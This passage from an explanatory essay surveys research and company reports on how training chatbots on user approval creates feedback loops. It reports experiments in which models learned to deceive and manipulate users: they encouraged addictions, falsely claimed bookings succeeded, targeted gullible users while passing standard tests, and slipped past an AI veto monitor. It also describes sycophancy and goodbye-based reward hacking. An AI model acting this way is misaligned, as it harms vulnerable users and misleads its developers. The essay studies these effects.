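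If the illustration uses a similar mixture, with only a quarter of the feedback coming from users whose taste has changed and the rest from new users, the gain falls from 0.4 to 0.1 and the loop settles at 0.42 instead of 0.63. Developers could therefore weaken the loop considerably without knowing how chatbots change people, provided they could find enough people whose taste hadn't changed. That may become difficult, since paid annotators use chatbots too.

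Other results from this model don't carry over as easily. Castro and colleagues suggest that RLHF, as another source of human input, might help preserve variety. This makes sense if people's tastes are fixed, but if their tastes have changed, their feedback would pass the change on to the next model. Also, people in their model who stop using the AI still contribute their writing, whereas people who leave a chatbot because they dislike deference no longer rate it.

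### Retraining on data that a model has changed

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues developed a general theory of models that change the data they are later trained on. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, if a bank's model rates an applicant as risky, the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default. The bank then retrains the model on defaults that the old model helped to cause.

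Let $\theta$ stand for the model's parameters and $D(\theta)$ for the data that appear when the bank uses that model. Each retraining finds the parameters with the smallest average error $\ell$ on the data that the last model produced:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

A model is performatively stable if retraining on its own data returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining leads to a single stable model if

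$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{\gamma} < 1$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can shift when the model changes, $L$ limits how much that shift can change the direction of training, and $\gamma$ measures how firmly the data determine a single best model. The fraction acts as the loop gain, because each retraining multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most this amount.

If the fraction is 1 or more, retraining may or may not settle. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender whose applicants adjusted details such as their number of open credit lines to look safer. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants adjusted a little, and failed to settle when they adjusted a lot. With a gentler method that made one small correction per round, retraining settled in some cases even though none of the values tested met the theoretical condition for that method. Meeting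 the condition therefore shows that a loop will settle, but breaking it doesn't prove that the loop will grow without limit. A loop can also fail to settle by swinging back and forth, if each new model produces data that push the next one in the opposite direction.

Two assumptions make the theorem hard to apply to chatbots. The first is that the error function is shaped like a bowl, with one lowest point, which isn't true of large neural networks. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) reformulates the problem for such networks by letting the data depend on a model's predictions instead of its parameters, but it still deals with classifiers. The second assumption is that a given model always produces the same data, no matter when someone deploys it. This rules out habits that build up over years, which are the main concern in the dependence loop.

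A stable model is also not always the best one. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time when the forecast for heads is 50%, and each extra ten points in the forecast adds two points to the true chance. Retraining settles at a forecast of 75%, which is correct because the forecast has raised the true chance to 75%. But a forecast of 83% has a lower average squared error, although the true chance is then only 77%. The higher forecast overstates the chance of heads, but it makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict.

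A forecast that matches the outcomes may have helped produce them. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) examines whether predictors are valuable if they shape their own data and still make predictions computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes. Similarly, high approval of a chatbot might mean that it serves its users well, or that they have grown used to it.

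### When a system gains by changing its users

Retraining in Perdomo and colleagues' model doesn't account for the advantage of making the coin more lopsided, because it always treats the latest data as given. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied what happens when a learning algorithm can find that kind of advantage. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. For example, a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by making better predictions or by changing its audience until their clicks are easier to predict. The incentive to change the audience can be hidden, meaning that it exists but the algorithm doesn't learn to act on it.

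In one test by Krueger and colleagues, an agent repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating reduced its immediate reward by half a point and raised its reward in the next round by one point. The researchers set the agent to maximise only its immediate reward, so it should have defected every time. With a basic learning method, it did. They then added an outer loop that trained many agents side by side and repeatedly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large groups, the agents often learned to cooperate, although the rewards were the same.

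A similar effect appeared in a simulated news recommender, where each recommendation changed readers' interests and their loyalty to the service. The outer loop improved accuracy faster but also changed readers' interests more. Above 60% accuracy, training with the outer loop changed the audience more than ordinary training did at the same accuracy. Rotating the algorithms among separate environments, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence, largely removed the effect in the simple tests but not in the recommender.

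A chatbot company that chooses between candidate models by how many users return might unintentionally create a similar outer loop. That choice could reward dependence even if none of the ratings used in training did. The pressure would probably be much weaker than in these simulations, because a company makes far fewer such choices.

The models in the illustration become more deferential because each one learns from the users it has, even though none is rewarded for changing them. If there were such a reward, the next model might also create the taste that it is best at satisfying. In experiments with simulated users, researchers can reward a model for approval and see whether it learns to influence them.

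### Whose preferences count

If an AI system changes what people approve of, their approval is no longer a neutral test of whether the change was good. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem by adapting the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a system that acts, observes the result and receives a reward. The reward function is normally fixed, but here it depends on the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions, which the system can change.

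Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. The first exposure earns a reward of −100, because Bob still objects, but each later one earns +100, so changing him earns the system a total of 100 over three steps. Bob's original preferences are best met by never showing him the theories, but his new ones are best met by always showing them. The researchers call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single course of action is best by the standards of every version of the person that the system could bring about.

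A comparison of eight possible goals for the system found that each either permits harmful influence or can be too cautious to be useful. Five of the goals show the range of problems.

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The system changes Bob, because his later approval outweighs his first objection |
| The person's at the start | If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps him that way even if he changes his mind |
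| The person's at the end | Bob's earlier objections don't count at all |
| The person's at the next step only | The system ignores delayed harm, such as the loss of trust that clickbait causes |
| Every version's, compared with the system doing nothing | Bob is safe, but the system may have to do nothing |

Carroll and colleagues see standard RLHF as closest to using the person's judgement at the end, because raters judge an answer after it has affected them. They also warn that regularly updating the reward model might not correct the problem, because someone the system has already changed may ask to stay that way. In the loop, a developer's newest feedback would then look like new evidence that people want deference.

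The mathematics can't show whether a change is harmful, because the same numbers can describe good influence. Therapy and education are meant to change people, and someone might object to a change at first and later be glad of it. Carroll and colleagues found that the influence on Bob could seem desirable when they retold his story with the same rewards.

The examples are deliberately simple and use made-up rewards. The analysis also assumes that the designer knows how each version of a person would judge every action. No chatbot company knows this, so the practical problem is harder. Measuring skill or wellbeing instead of approval would avoid part of the problem, but someone would still have to decide how much a lost skill matters if the person no longer minds losing it.

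## Experiments that put a model and its users in a loop

Three research teams have built parts of the loop with real models and run them.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained language models on the approval of simulated users. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested whether short-sighted ratings cause such behaviour by comparing ratings given straight after a chatbot's advice with those given once the outcome was known. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, studied the human side of the loop by training an AI on slightly biased judgements and having new people work with it. None of the three studies covered all five links in the loop.

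| Link | Williams and colleagues | Liang and colleagues | Glickman and Sharot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People reward compliance | Assumed in the simulated users | Partly, since real people rated misleading advice highly | No, people gave judgements, not ratings |
| 2. Training increases it | Yes | Yes, for misleading advice | A parallel case, in which training enlarged a bias |
| 3. Use changes habits | No | No | Yes, for judgements within one session |
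| 4. Changed users give different feedback | Only as a scripted event in one setting | No | Partly, since their judgements changed |
| 5. Later models train on it | Repeated rounds, but with unchanged users | No | No |

### Training on the approval of simulated users

Companies get thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for free and have a commercial interest in pleasing users. Williams and colleagues studied what a model learns from such ratings if some users approve of answers that harm them. They call a user "gameable" if a model can win that user's positive feedback by harmful means.

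Because thumbs ratings don't compare two answers, the researchers used Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from separate examples marked as good or bad. Each round had four steps:

1. The current model talked with simulated users.
2. A language model playing the user rated the replies from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers kept the top sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up examples and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down examples.
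4. KTO made replies like the thumbs-up examples likelier and replies like the thumbs-down examples less likely. The updated model then started the next round.

Out of 160 conversations, ten would count as praised and ten as criticised, and the other 140 would not be used. The rounds continued until the ratings stopped rising. The experiment started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already been through safety training, and the same model played most of the users.

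Another model wrote about 128,000 opening situations, which fell into four settings.

| Setting | What wins approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful urge, such as gambling or drug use | Encourage the urge, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking assistance | News of a successful booking, although the booking tool fails and the user can't see the error | Claim success, carry on as if nothing had failed, or talk the user out of booking |
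| Action advice | A good mood later in the conversation, which follows if the user does something risky | Leave out the risks and nudge the user to go ahead |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user's politics | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared in all four settings within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction was thinking of taking medication from work and selling it to pay for tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her on how to hide it.

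Training might not have produced this result, even though the simulated users rewarded such answers. KTO can reinforce a new behaviour only after it appears through random variation in a model's replies, and the best-rated behaviour was often the opposite of what the model had learned in safety training. Three models from Google's Gemma 2 family, the largest with 27 billion parameters, showed similar effects. A simpler method that trained only on the best-rated conversations produced them too, though more slowly and less reliably. The effect therefore doesn't depend on KTO or on one model. But all these models are small and old by the standards of 2026, and the experiments don't show how strongly a current assistant would respond to the same training.

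These experiments are good evidence for the second link, but they assume the first. The researchers told the simulated users what to like, so the results can't show how many real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging an addiction. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of their settings are unrealistic, especially the booking tool that keeps failing and the risky acts that turn out well, but they argue that it is enough for a small minority of real users to give this kind of feedback.

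The simulated users also formed no habits. Each round used new users with the same weaknesses, so none returned with tastes altered by an earlier conversation. Williams and colleagues chose the term "feedback gaming" over the older "feedback tampering" partly because they felt that "tampering" implies a deeper and more lasting change in the user.

Action advice is a partial exception. The model's answer affects whether the user does something risky, and doing it affects how the user rates the rest of the conversation. This is a very short version of the third and fourth links, and the model learned to exploit it. But the researchers had scripted the user's mood to improve after the risky act, so the experiment shows that training can exploit a change in users without showing that users change this way.

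They also tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, which would be more relevant to dependence because it builds up slowly. Training became unstable, and harm did not increase much beyond what they saw with one or two steps. They expect better training methods to make long-term manipulation more effective, but their experiments don't show this.

### When only a few users are susceptible

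Probably not everyone who tells a chatbot about an addiction wants encouragement, so the researchers divided users in the therapy conversations into two groups. Each conversation came with notes that the chatbot had supposedly stored about the user. The notes on gameable users implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot therapist. The notes on other users implied that they were independent and made their own decisions, and these users approved of more appropriate answers.

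Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the model learned to encourage their harmful urges while behaving appropriately with the other 98%. Treating the two groups differently earned it the highest ratings from both.

In the mathematical illustration, feedback from unaffected people could greatly weaken the loop, but only on the assumption that the model treats everyone alike. If a model can tell users apart, feedback from the unaffected majority does little to protect anyone else. The number of gameable conversations may also matter more than their share, because 2% of ten million rated conversations is 200,000, which is plenty for a model to learn from.

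In this experiment, users' dependence is a cause of bad advice, not a result of it. The notes described some users as overdependent from the start, and the model learned that such users reward validation. If a real product learned the same pattern, its most dependent users would get its worst answers. Testing whether those answers would deepen their dependence would require users whose dependence can change.

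The word "gullible" might make gameable users easy to identify, so Williams and colleagues tried other cues, this time with equal numbers of gameable and other users. In one version, the only difference between the groups was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target the red group faster than it had learned to target users whose notes mentioned gullibility. The researchers suggest that describing someone as gullible may make a safety-trained model more careful at first, so it takes longer to learn that harmful answers earn high ratings.

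Another version removed the stored notes and left only subtle hints in the opening messages. The model struggled to tell the groups apart after one message but had no trouble after two. When both groups began with identical messages, it had to identify the gameable users during the conversation and often got it wrong. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and in 20% of those with the others. Less information about users therefore made the targeting less precise, but the mistakes meant that people who had never rewarded harmful answers also received them.

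A model usually knows nothing about the paid annotators who will judge its answers, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general, not ones tailored to an individual's weaknesses. Williams and colleagues cite research by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF led models to mislead human annotators about factual and coding questions. Annotator feedback can therefore still be gamed, but it gives models less opportunity to target individuals than user feedback does.

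The researchers also told one of their trained models to write out its reasoning before answering, and it almost always defended harmful advice as good for the user. In one case, it wrote of a man with a drug addiction, "I need to validate his beliefs to keep him coming back to therapy." The remark is striking because return visits played no part in the training, but it is weak evidence that the model had learned to keep people dependent. The instructions had repeatedly pressed the model for deeper motives, and written reasoning may not reflect what actually produces an answer.

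### Why the remedies often failed

Williams and colleagues first tried adding ordinary safety data to every round, using two public collections of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the training examples.

Their second approach was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, veto conversations in which the chatbot had behaved harmfully. A vetoed conversation could no longer serve as a thumbs-up example, however much the simulated user had liked it. The team tested four versions:

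- a general instruction to identify harmful behaviour
- a written set of principles to judge by
- a five-point harm scale, with a veto for anything above 2
- a rule that turned vetoed conversations into thumbs-down examples instead of discarding them

Vetoes often reduced harm, but none of the four versions was clearly best, and combining their advantages didn't reliably help.

In therapy talk and political questions, the second model vetoed most of the bad conversations, but the chatbot still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline ones that got through. Even if every remaining answer is acceptable on its own, training can make the model more indulgent than any answer in the data when slightly more indulgent answers consistently get better ratings.

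In booking assistance and action advice, the second model failed to detect much of the harm. It had access to the failed booking attempts, and its instructions said that hiding errors from the user was deceptive. This stopped the chatbot from learning to claim false success, but it learned to steer people away from booking at all. Carroll (2024), in *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the experiments, gives the example of a user who wanted tickets for an international film festival. The chatbot replied that watching subtitles for several films can be tiring and suggested starting with a shorter film.

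This may be worse for the user than a lie, because someone who wrongly believes they have a booking will eventually find out, while someone who has lost interest in the festival may never realise why. Carroll compares the problem to a game of "whack a mole", because the incentive remains after each fix and the manipulation returns in a subtler form.

During the talk, a listener asked whether developers could identify gameable users and exclude their ratings from training. Carroll thought the idea might have merit, because the trained model sometimes identified the trait that made a user vulnerable in its written reasoning, but he had no results. Excluding these ratings would remove the reward for exploiting these users, but it would also remove their complaints, and a developer who excluded dependent users entirely would be even less likely to notice that they were worse off.

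These results count against the hope that a company can train hard on users' approval and fix the side effects afterwards. The remedies left the ratings themselves unchanged, so the results aren't evidence against developers' other options, such as giving less weight to user feedback or not training on it.

### What standard tests missed

Williams and colleagues gave the trained models two public tests for sycophancy and one for toxic language. The first sycophancy test checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests one. The second checks whether it gives more positive feedback on a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution when the user claims to like it or to have written it. In the toxicity test, a model completes unfinished sentences, and a program scores the completions.

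Test scores often barely changed, even for models trained entirely on gameable users. When 2% of users in therapy talk were gameable, the trained model's scores were no different from the original model's. Adding safety data during training improved the scores in therapy talk but did not make the model much less harmful, so a developer relying on the tests could have concluded that the safety data had worked.

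This is partly because the models target certain users, and the test questions contain no sign that the user is dependent or gullible. But targeting can't explain the results for models trained only on gameable users. Those models also hadn't just learned tricks that worked in one setting. For example, a model trained on action advice also lied about bookings. It is more likely that the tests measure something else, since a model can learn to approve of a gambler's plans without becoming more willing to change its answer to a quiz question.

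Testers could instead add users' stored notes to the test questions, which would probably reveal more of the harmful behaviour. Checking short notes from time to time would take few resources, but checking for clues spread over months of conversation would take more. Testers would also need to include the right clues, and few would think to try a favourite colour. Even then, the failed vetoes suggest that an AI judge could miss subtler manipulation.

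Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting conversations like those used in training. An AI judge could recognise, for instance, when a model openly encouraged harm in a therapy conversation. But only the developer has access to such conversations, and independent testers using only public benchmarks would have found little wrong with these models.

### Ratings given after the consequences are known

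Users in the booking experiment approved of false news because they hadn't yet discovered it was false. Liang and colleagues tested how much of the problem comes from this short-sightedness.

Someone who rates a chatbot's advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out. The chatbot influences that prediction, so it can get a better rating by making the person too optimistic. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), the user makes a decision, a separate simulation works out the result, and the rater sees that result before rating the advice. The simulation can make mistakes, but the chatbot's claims don't affect what the simulation shows about the product, so exaggerating doesn't improve the chatbot's rating.

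In the main test, a chatbot could see the prices and features of three products, and a simulated customer had to ask about them before choosing one or none. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked a required feature scored −1. If the product met the requirement, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. A customer who paid $500 when the cheapest suitable television cost $400 would score 0.8.

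Training chatbots on immediate ratings made simulated customers more satisfied, while the true value of their purchases fell below zero. One chatbot said that two televisions had the 8K resolution a customer needed, when neither did. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction and true value rose together, and the chatbot correctly said that none of the televisions had 8K resolution. The same language model gave the ratings in both cases, so the difference came from when it rated the chatbot and the information it had by then.

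Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with chatbots trained in these two ways.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

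People were almost equally satisfied with the two chatbots until they learned what they had bought, so a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating at the end of the conversation would have given almost no information about which chatbot served them better.

This also fits what Williams and colleagues found with standard tests. On one sycophancy measure, where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685, the model trained on immediate ratings scored 0.700, and the model trained on hindsight ratings scored 0.667. The differences are small, even though one of these models had learned to mislead customers badly.

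Short-sighted feedback is therefore enough to make training harmful in this setting, and correcting it helps. The result doesn't carry over easily to dependence. A single purchase reveals whether a product has 8K resolution. But for the person who has a chatbot write every difficult message to their partner, each message might look like a success in hindsight, because the partner replied kindly. The loss of skill would appear only after many messages, and to include it in a rating, the simulation would have to predict what months of use do to a person. Researchers would need to know how strong the third link is before they could build that simulation. Liang and colleagues note that a simple simulation may not be enough when causes and effects unfold over a long period.

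The length of the delay matters too. In the action-advice setting, users felt good just after doing something risky, so a rating at that moment would reward the harmful advice. Waiting longer might fix this, but if the advice has changed what the person wants, the later rating will reflect their changed preferences. The mathematical work on influenceable preferences showed that someone whom a system has changed may approve of the change. The shoppers did not have this problem because their requirements stayed fixed, so they could recognise a bad purchase.

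### People who learned from a biased AI

Glickman and Sharot used real people and a task with correct answers, which let them measure bias at each step. They showed 50 people arrays of 12 faces for half a second each and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Half of the arrays were more sad, but people answered "more sad" slightly more than half the time. Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition network on those 5,000 answers and had 50 new people do the task with the network's help.

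| Step | Share judged "more sad" (correct share: 50%) |
|---|---|
| First group of people | 53.08% |
| Network trained on their answers | 65.33% |
| New group, before working with the network | 49.9% |
| New group, average while working with the network | 56.3% |
| New group, final block of trials | 61.44% |

The figures for the new group come from the judgements each person made before seeing the network's answer to that array. People had therefore learned the network's bias and applied it to new faces, rather than simply copying its answers.

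Noise in the training data explains why the network exaggerated the bias. When the researchers trained it on accurate answers with a 3-point lean towards "more sad", it reproduced the 3-point lean. When they trained it on random answers with the same lean, it labelled every array "more sad". If the faces don't help predict the answers, the network can best match the data by always choosing the slightly more common answer.

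RLHF can exaggerate a weak and inconsistent preference among raters. Suppose that raters pick a compliant answer over a less compliant one 53% of the time, that all compliant answers get one score and all less compliant answers get another, and that the original model gives each kind half the time. The two scores then differ by about 0.12. If the penalty for departing from the original model has a weight of $\beta = 1$, fully optimised training would produce 53% compliant answers. With $\beta = 0.1$, it would produce 77%.

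When the researchers replaced the network with human advisers who had seen the first group's answers, the advisers showed about the same bias as that group, and the final group didn't become significantly more biased. People also changed their answer in 32.72% of cases when an AI disagreed with them, but in only 11.27% when another person did.

The network's consistent bias and people's belief that they were dealing with an AI both contributed to this effect. When the researchers told people that the network was another person, the share of "more sad" judgements rose from 50.5% in the first block to 55.28% in the last. When they presented human answers as coming from an AI, the share rose from 49.0% to 54.6%. Both increases were smaller than when people used an AI and knew it was one.

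The same kind of learning can be useful. In a second task, people estimated the percentage of moving dots travelling to the right while working with programs that were accurate, biased or erratic. The accurate program reduced people's average error from 15.03 to 13.48 percentage points, and the biased one made their estimates more biased. These two programs influenced people equally, but people believed the accurate one had influenced them more. If users are similarly unaware of how a chatbot affects them, asking them whether it has changed their habits will miss some of the change.

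A third experiment used pictures from Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When asked for financial managers, it showed White men in 85% of its pictures. Participants chose a White man as the most likely financial manager 32.36% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38.20% afterwards. Participants who instead saw abstract patterns showed no such increase. A real product can therefore shift social judgements as well, at least briefly. Glickman and Sharot did not establish how long any of these effects last.

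Their work provides the best evidence among these three studies that using an AI can change what people later contribute. But the contributions were judgements about faces, dots and pictures, not approval of a chatbot's answers, and nobody became dependent or learned to give orders. People can pick up a bias from a system without depending on it. A bias is also easier to correct when there is a right answer to check against, and there is none for how much compliance a person should want. The first group corrected much of their bias without any help, choosing "more sad" 56.72% of the time in their first block of trials and 51.87% after that.

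Glickman and Sharot call the result a feedback loop, although they never trained a second network on the new group's answers. The first network's bias was about five times that of the people it learned from (15.33 points against 3.08). The new group's bias rose by an average of about 0.42 points for each point of bias in the network (6.4 divided by 15.33). As a rough guess, if both ratios held for another round, the loop gain (their product) would be about 2, and the second network would be much more biased than the first.

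That estimate probably overstates the danger outside the laboratory. The fivefold increase came from one noisy set of answers and couldn't continue for long, because a network can't label more than 100% of arrays "more sad". The new group saw the network's answer on every trial. Answers collected a week later, or from people who had worked with several different systems, might show much less bias. Training the second network would have been a small addition to the experiment and would have provided a measurement to use in place of the estimate.

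## What happened when companies trained on user reactions

In the experiments with simulated users, the researchers decided in advance which answers people would approve of. Meta, OpenAI and Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with artificial friends and fictional characters, have trained their chatbots on the reactions of real customers, and each has published some results. These results help test whether people reward compliance and whether training on their reactions makes models more compliant, but they contain almost nothing about whether the customers changed.

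### Turning hearts into a reward

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can give a reply a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. Only about one message in a thousand gets one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe how Meta turned these hearts into a training reward. They argue that annotators who follow a company's guidelines may not want what ordinary users want.

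Researchers trained a reward model to predict the chance that a reply would receive a heart, using a million examples, a tenth of which had received one. They then checked it against ten past versions of Meta's chat model, none of which Meta had trained to earn hearts. For each version, they averaged the predicted scores of its answers to the same 10,000 prompts and compared that average with the change in the rate of hearts when real users tried the version. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 is perfect. Meta could therefore estimate, before releasing a new model, how many hearts it would earn.

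Han and colleagues chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts had the strongest link with retention (whether people keep using a product). When the share of hearts a person gave on their first day was ten percentage points higher, their odds of being active in the second week were 8% higher. The same difference in thumbs-up was linked to 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down to 7% lower odds. The analysis adjusted for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but someone who already likes a chatbot will probably both give it hearts and come back. A model trained to earn hearts therefore wouldn't necessarily keep more users, and Han and colleagues did not report whether theirs did.

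### What the models learned

The team trained three versions of a Llama 3 model, changing only the weight given to hearts. All three also had a reward for helpfulness, based on annotators' preferences, and one for safety. In an A/B test, Meta then randomly assigned users to one of the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

| Measure | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
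|---|---|---|---|
| Change in live rate of hearts | Baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Acceptable requests refused in tests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is well supported, with a margin of error from about 19% to 37%, but the smaller gain could be anywhere from 1% to 19%. Both margins assume that prompts are independent, but one person may have sent many, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The gains are also relative to a very low starting rate of about 1 heart per thousand messages, which rose to about 1.3 in the version that gave hearts the most weight.

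The most visible change was a more cheerful tone with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Emotional reliance could plausibly develop in these conversations, but the test didn't measure it.

The version with the most weight on hearts also began ending conversations for no reason, and said goodbye again and again to someone who was typing gibberish. People often give a heart as they leave, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. Saying goodbye to get hearts is an example of reward hacking, in which a model scores well in a way its developers didn't intend. The version with less weight on hearts didn't repeat itself like this, but in one example it answered a greeting with a farewell. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

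In this case, training on approval made chatbots more likely to end conversations, because of when people tend to give hearts. This complicates the idea that such training makes chatbots try to keep users talking. Rewarding them for getting the user to send another message would instead encourage them to prolong conversations.

Han and colleagues noticed that their reward model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because people rarely put a heart on a refusal. Filtering out such examples made little difference. The lack of hearts on refusals is direct evidence from a real product that users reward compliance, but training on hearts didn't make the models much more compliant. Unsafe answers became slightly more common, and refusals of acceptable requests hardly changed. The separate safety reward, which the team relied on to counter this bias, may explain the small effect, but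 they did not train a version without it.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. By 27 April, the company could see that the model was too eager to please. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first public explanation, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

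OpenAI published a longer account on 2 May. The update had added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the user ratings had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

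OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the thumbs data. The episode therefore doesn't prove that thumbs ratings alone caused the problem. The explanation is plausible, though, because Meta's controlled experiment showed the same trade-off, with the helpfulness score falling as the weight on hearts rose.

OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before release:

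- Its automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests it used for release decisions measured sycophancy.
- The small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. Sycophancy wasn't on the list of things they had been asked to look for, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

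OpenAI released the update anyway because trial users liked it, a decision it later called wrong. Users' approval had also been used as a reward in training, so a trial that relied on it was unlikely to reveal that the model had learned to please people too much.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with personality, reliability or deception as grounds for blocking a release, even if the A/B results looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some updates early. In its first statement, it had promised to revise its use of feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". That could help when people come to regret following a chatbot's advice, as hindsight ratings did in the shopping experiment, but it would help less with someone who has grown used to constant agreement and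 is satisfied with it.

Users had the new version for only a few days, so the episode can't show what happens when people whose habits have changed give the next round of feedback. It does show that users can slow the loop, since OpenAI was watching their feedback when it decided to reverse the update. But the change was sudden and obvious. If a model became slightly more agreeable with each release, people might never notice enough to complain.

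### Chai and the value of a returning user

Chai had trained a reward model on users' behaviour two years earlier, and was open about its aim. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* that a social chatbot should above all be engaging and entertaining. Paying people to rank replies was slow and expensive, so they judged replies by what users did next. A reply counted as good if the user kept talking after it, and as bad if they pressed the button to generate a different one.

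Chai used these signals to select replies, not to change the chatbot's weights. For each turn, the chatbot wrote four replies, and the reward model picked the one to send. Because this method can choose only among replies the chatbot already produces, it is a milder form of optimisation than RLHF.

It still had a large effect. Chai gave separate groups of new users a chatbot with one of three reward models, or with none, and followed them for 30 days.

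| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. The changes are relative, so if 10% of users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30.3% increase would bring that to about 13%.

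The reward that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. Rewarding the chatbot for avoiding replies that people wanted to replace barely lengthened conversations, but brought back twice as many extra users. This suggests that people returned partly because they got fewer bad replies, which is ordinary preference reinforcement and not concerning in itself. Some may also have found the app harder to leave, but a count of active users doesn't measure that.

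Explicit ratings were a poor guide to engagement. When Chai asked users to rate a reply from one to four stars, they gave the top score 84% of the time. A reward model trained to predict top scores had no clear effect on conversation length, and the best star-based model increased it by only about 10%. A company that wants longer conversations therefore has a commercial reason to prefer behavioural signals.

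The preprint is unfinished, with an "X" where some numbers should be, though not in these results. It is also a company's report on its own product.

### Fifteen generations of retraining

Irvine and colleagues ended with a plan for a "data fly-wheel", which would retrain the chatbot and the reward model in turn on the latest conversations. Meta has since built something similar for the AI characters that people can create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of these models, eight of which Meta released to the public from July 2024 onwards.

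Meta's stated goal was engagement. After each release, it filtered and sampled the new conversations, had annotators judge replies, trained new reward models and used them to train the next chatbot. Seven of the eight public models increased engagement in week-long A/B tests. The best results were an 8.8% increase in what Meta calls engagement breadth and a 19.4% increase in engagement depth.

Meta found user reactions too noisy to serve as the main reward. It tried five signals and kept two, a thumbs-up and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes, and used them only to help select training examples. The main reward came from paid annotators. But Meta asked them to rank replies by how engaging they were, so using annotators didn't keep its commercial goal of engagement out of the training.

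The annotators also checked for false refusals every time. Meta measured how often the models followed instructions, and the rate rose from 59.2% to 84.8%. These instructions described a character's personality, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that the models became more compliant with users. A model that plays a stubborn character well may be less compliant with them.

Nie and colleagues provide the clearest published example of the loop's last step, since each new model learned from conversations that people had with earlier ones. Meta deliberately balanced its samples to serve both newcomers and its heaviest users, so the data included the people most likely to have changed. An A/B test can't show whether they had changed, because it compares two models over the same week with similar users. If two years of chatting with AI characters had altered everyone's taste, both groups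 would have the altered taste.

### Chatbots that make it hard to leave

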